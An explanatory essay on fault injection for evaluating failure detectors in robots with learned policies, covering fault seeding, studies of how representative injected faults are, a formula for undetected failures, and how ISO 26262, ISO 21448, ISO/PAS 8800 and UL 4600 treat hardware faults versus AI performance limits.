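Programmers tried to draw conclusions from planted faults long before anyone did so with robots. In fault seeding, which Harlan Mills of IBM proposed in the early 1970s, someone secretly adds bugs to a program before the testers examine it. If the testers find 40 of 50 planted bugs, they have presumably found 80 percent of the real ones too. If they have found 20 real bugs, there should be five more to find.

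The calculation depends on real bugs being as easy to find as planted ones. If they are only half as easy to find, the testers have found 40 percent of them, so there are 50 real bugs and 30 are left. The testers can't tell this from the planted bugs, because they would find the same share of those in either case. A coverage figure from injected faults depends on the same assumption.

In a doctoral thesis on injecting software faults, Natella calls injected bugs representative if they reflect the bugs that remain after development. Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues (2013) tested whether injected bugs meet this standard in *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection*, with more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems. They injected bugs using G-SWFIT, an established technique, and ran the systems' regression tests, which developers repeat after each change. Up to 72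 percent of the injected bugs were not representative, because the regression tests consistently caught them and a developer would have fixed them before anyone used the software.

The share varies widely. In *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software* (2010), Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues injected more than 40,000 bugs into a database system and judged that 15 percent would not have escaped testing. In both studies, the researchers propose ways to remove the unrealistic bugs, and the 2013 method does this automatically with a classifier. But even after this filtering, the injected bugs that escape the regression tests may still differ from the real bugs that escape them.

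Something similar probably happens with robots. A camera that is dead when the robot starts would fail a simple start-up check, so a detector that runs during the task would rarely face it, but a connector that works loose after an hour would pass the check. A test that consists mainly of cameras dead from the start may therefore measure the detector on faults that someone would already have repaired.

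Unrepresentative faults can even lead an experimenter to rank products wrongly by reliability. One way to compare two products is to inject the same standard set of bugs into both and see which product tolerates more of them. Popov and Strigini object that each product already has its own real bugs, which may have little in common with the standard set, so the more reliable product could tolerate fewer of the injected bugs. They still consider injection useful for debugging and as a basic test of competent design, and Schirmeier and colleagues agree that faults don't have to be representative if the purpose is to find weaknesses. For example, an unrealistic fault that crashes the detector still reveals a bug in it.

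### A fault list for a learned policy

An engineer can list a robot's hardware parts, the ways each one breaks and, with good records, how often. It is much harder to know what to list for a learned policy that drops one cup in ten even when no hardware is broken.

No single weight in a robot's neural network is wrong in the way that a jammed wheel is, though the weights are an obvious place to look for the cause of a failure. Gaps in the training data, such as a lack of transparent cups, are closer to being causes. But every training set lacks countless things, and developers often discover which ones matter only after the robot has failed.

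The remaining option is to list situations instead of faults. If *q*(*x*) is the probability that the robot meets situation *x*, *f*(*x*) the probability that the policy fails in it and *d*(*x*) the probability that a failure detector notices, then the probability of an undetected failure in a task is

*U* = Σ *q*(*x*) *f*(*x*) [1 − *d*(*x*)]

This looks like the coverage formula, but the weights now describe the robot's surroundings rather than its parts, and they can change quickly. The policy in Agia's box task failed more than six times as often when the boxes had unfamiliar sizes and proportions. If a warehouse switched suppliers, the failure rate could jump similarly even if the robot's components had not aged.

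The failures also don't come from a part that can be repaired. Freeing a jammed wheel lets the robot drive as it did before, but retraining a policy on transparent cups also changes how it handles every other cup, so the policy may start to fail where it used to succeed.

Retraining a policy can also make its detector less effective. Suppose a policy fails in 10 percent of tasks and its detector catches nine out of ten failures, leaving undetected failures in 1 percent of tasks. Retraining cuts the failure rate to 5 percent, but mostly by removing obvious failures, and the detector catches only two out of five of those that remain. Undetected failures have then tripled to 3 percent of tasks. Popov and Strigini describe this effect for bug fixes in ordinary software. They note that a checker's coverage can be defined only for a specified component or population of components. They don't discuss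 machine learning, but a retrained policy is a different component in this sense, so earlier results for its detector may no longer hold.

### Two kinds of risk

Engineers still have good reason to inject faults into robots with learned policies. These robots' cameras freeze, their processors flip bits and their network connections drop messages, as in any other robot, and engineers can list these faults and estimate their rates. A frozen wrist camera often made π0.5 press with great force, which nobody would have learned by watching a robot without the fault fail at its task. Measuring such effects takes many runs with and without the fault, but the results are still meaningful.

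The case against relying on injection is that these faults may account for only a small part of the failures. Let ν be the number of tasks per hour, *f* the share of them that fail with nothing broken and *D* the share of those failures that the failure detector catches. The combined rate of undetected trouble is then roughly

*R* = λ(1 − *C*) + ν*f*(1 − *D*)

Suppose a robot has a component fault once every 24 hours and its fault detector has a coverage of 93.1 percent. The robot does one task a minute and fails 7 percent of them, about as often as π0.5 did in simulation without a fault. Its failure detector catches 90 percent of these failures. The robot would then have an undetected component fault about every two weeks and an undetected failed task about every two and a half hours. A perfect fault detector would reduce *R* by less than 1 percent.

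The calculation counts a frozen camera as a single event, although the camera might spoil every task until someone notices. It also treats a dropped sponge and a crushed hand as equally bad. Component faults can still deserve most of the attention if they are rare but much more dangerous than policy failures. They would also make up a larger share of undetected failures as policies improve. If the policy failed in one task in 100,000, its undetected failures would be rarer than the undetected component faults.

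Fault injection can cover part of the second term if the experimenter imitates a learned component's mistakes instead of a hardware fault, as Nascimento and colleagues did with false perceptions. Deleting a car from the perception data shows how the rest of the system copes with a missed car, but not how often a real perception network would miss one.

Injected mistakes also have to resemble real ones. A network may miss the same dark car for three seconds because of low sun, just when the driver ahead is braking, whereas a program that deletes cars at random is as likely to delete one at an easy moment as at a difficult one. Natella, Winter and colleagues (2018) note in *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces* that testers of ordinary software often imitate a faulty component with flipped bits, error codes or random values, and that it is unclear whether real bugs have such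 effects.

### How the standards divide the problem

The standards for road vehicles treat the two kinds of risk separately. ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, assigns each hazard a level from A to D (highest risk) based on how severe the harm could be, how well the driver could control the situation, and the exposure. In the standard, exposure means how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, though Concas and colleagues describe it as the probability that the failure occurs.

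The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 recommends fault injection to test whether safety mechanisms work, more strongly at the higher safety integrity levels. It also sets a hardware target that closely resembles the coverage formula. At level D, at least 99 percent of the failure rate of safety-related hardware should come from faults that are harmless on their own or that a safety mechanism covers. Each fault counts in proportion to its rate, so a mechanism that covers many rare faults but misses one common one will not reach the target.

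ISO 21448, rather than ISO 26262, applies when a car brakes for a shadow while all its parts are working. It covers hazards from inadequate specifications and from the limited performance of sensors and algorithms, and it became a full standard in 2022, after the preliminary version that Concas and colleagues discuss. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an oddly shaped trailer, and try to reduce the number of dangerous situations that nobody has thought of. They can inject inputs that trigger the hazardous behaviour, working from a list of situations instead of a list of broken parts.

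ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies both approaches to AI in road vehicles. It covers random hardware errors, systematic errors and inadequate outputs of AI components, so its scope includes both a flipped bit in a network's weights and a network that overlooks people in wheelchairs. An engineer can inject the flipped bit to test its effect, but needs pictures of people in wheelchairs to test whether the network overlooks them.

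UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a safety standard for vehicles without a human driver. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. A fault injection experiment might support the claim that the car detects a frozen camera within half a second. Concas and colleagues note that the standard doesn't prescribe particular technologies or set performance benchmarks for road tests, so the developer has to justify the choice of evidence.

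Measuring the failure rate by driving alone is impractical. Concas and colleagues cite an example by Koopman and colleagues of a million cars that each drive for an hour a day. If the fleet is allowed one catastrophic failure every 1,000 days, the cars must average a billion hours of driving between such failures. Demonstrating this with 95 percent confidence would take about three billion hours of driving without a catastrophic failure. The whole fleet would need more than eight years, during which the developers would have to leave the software unchanged.
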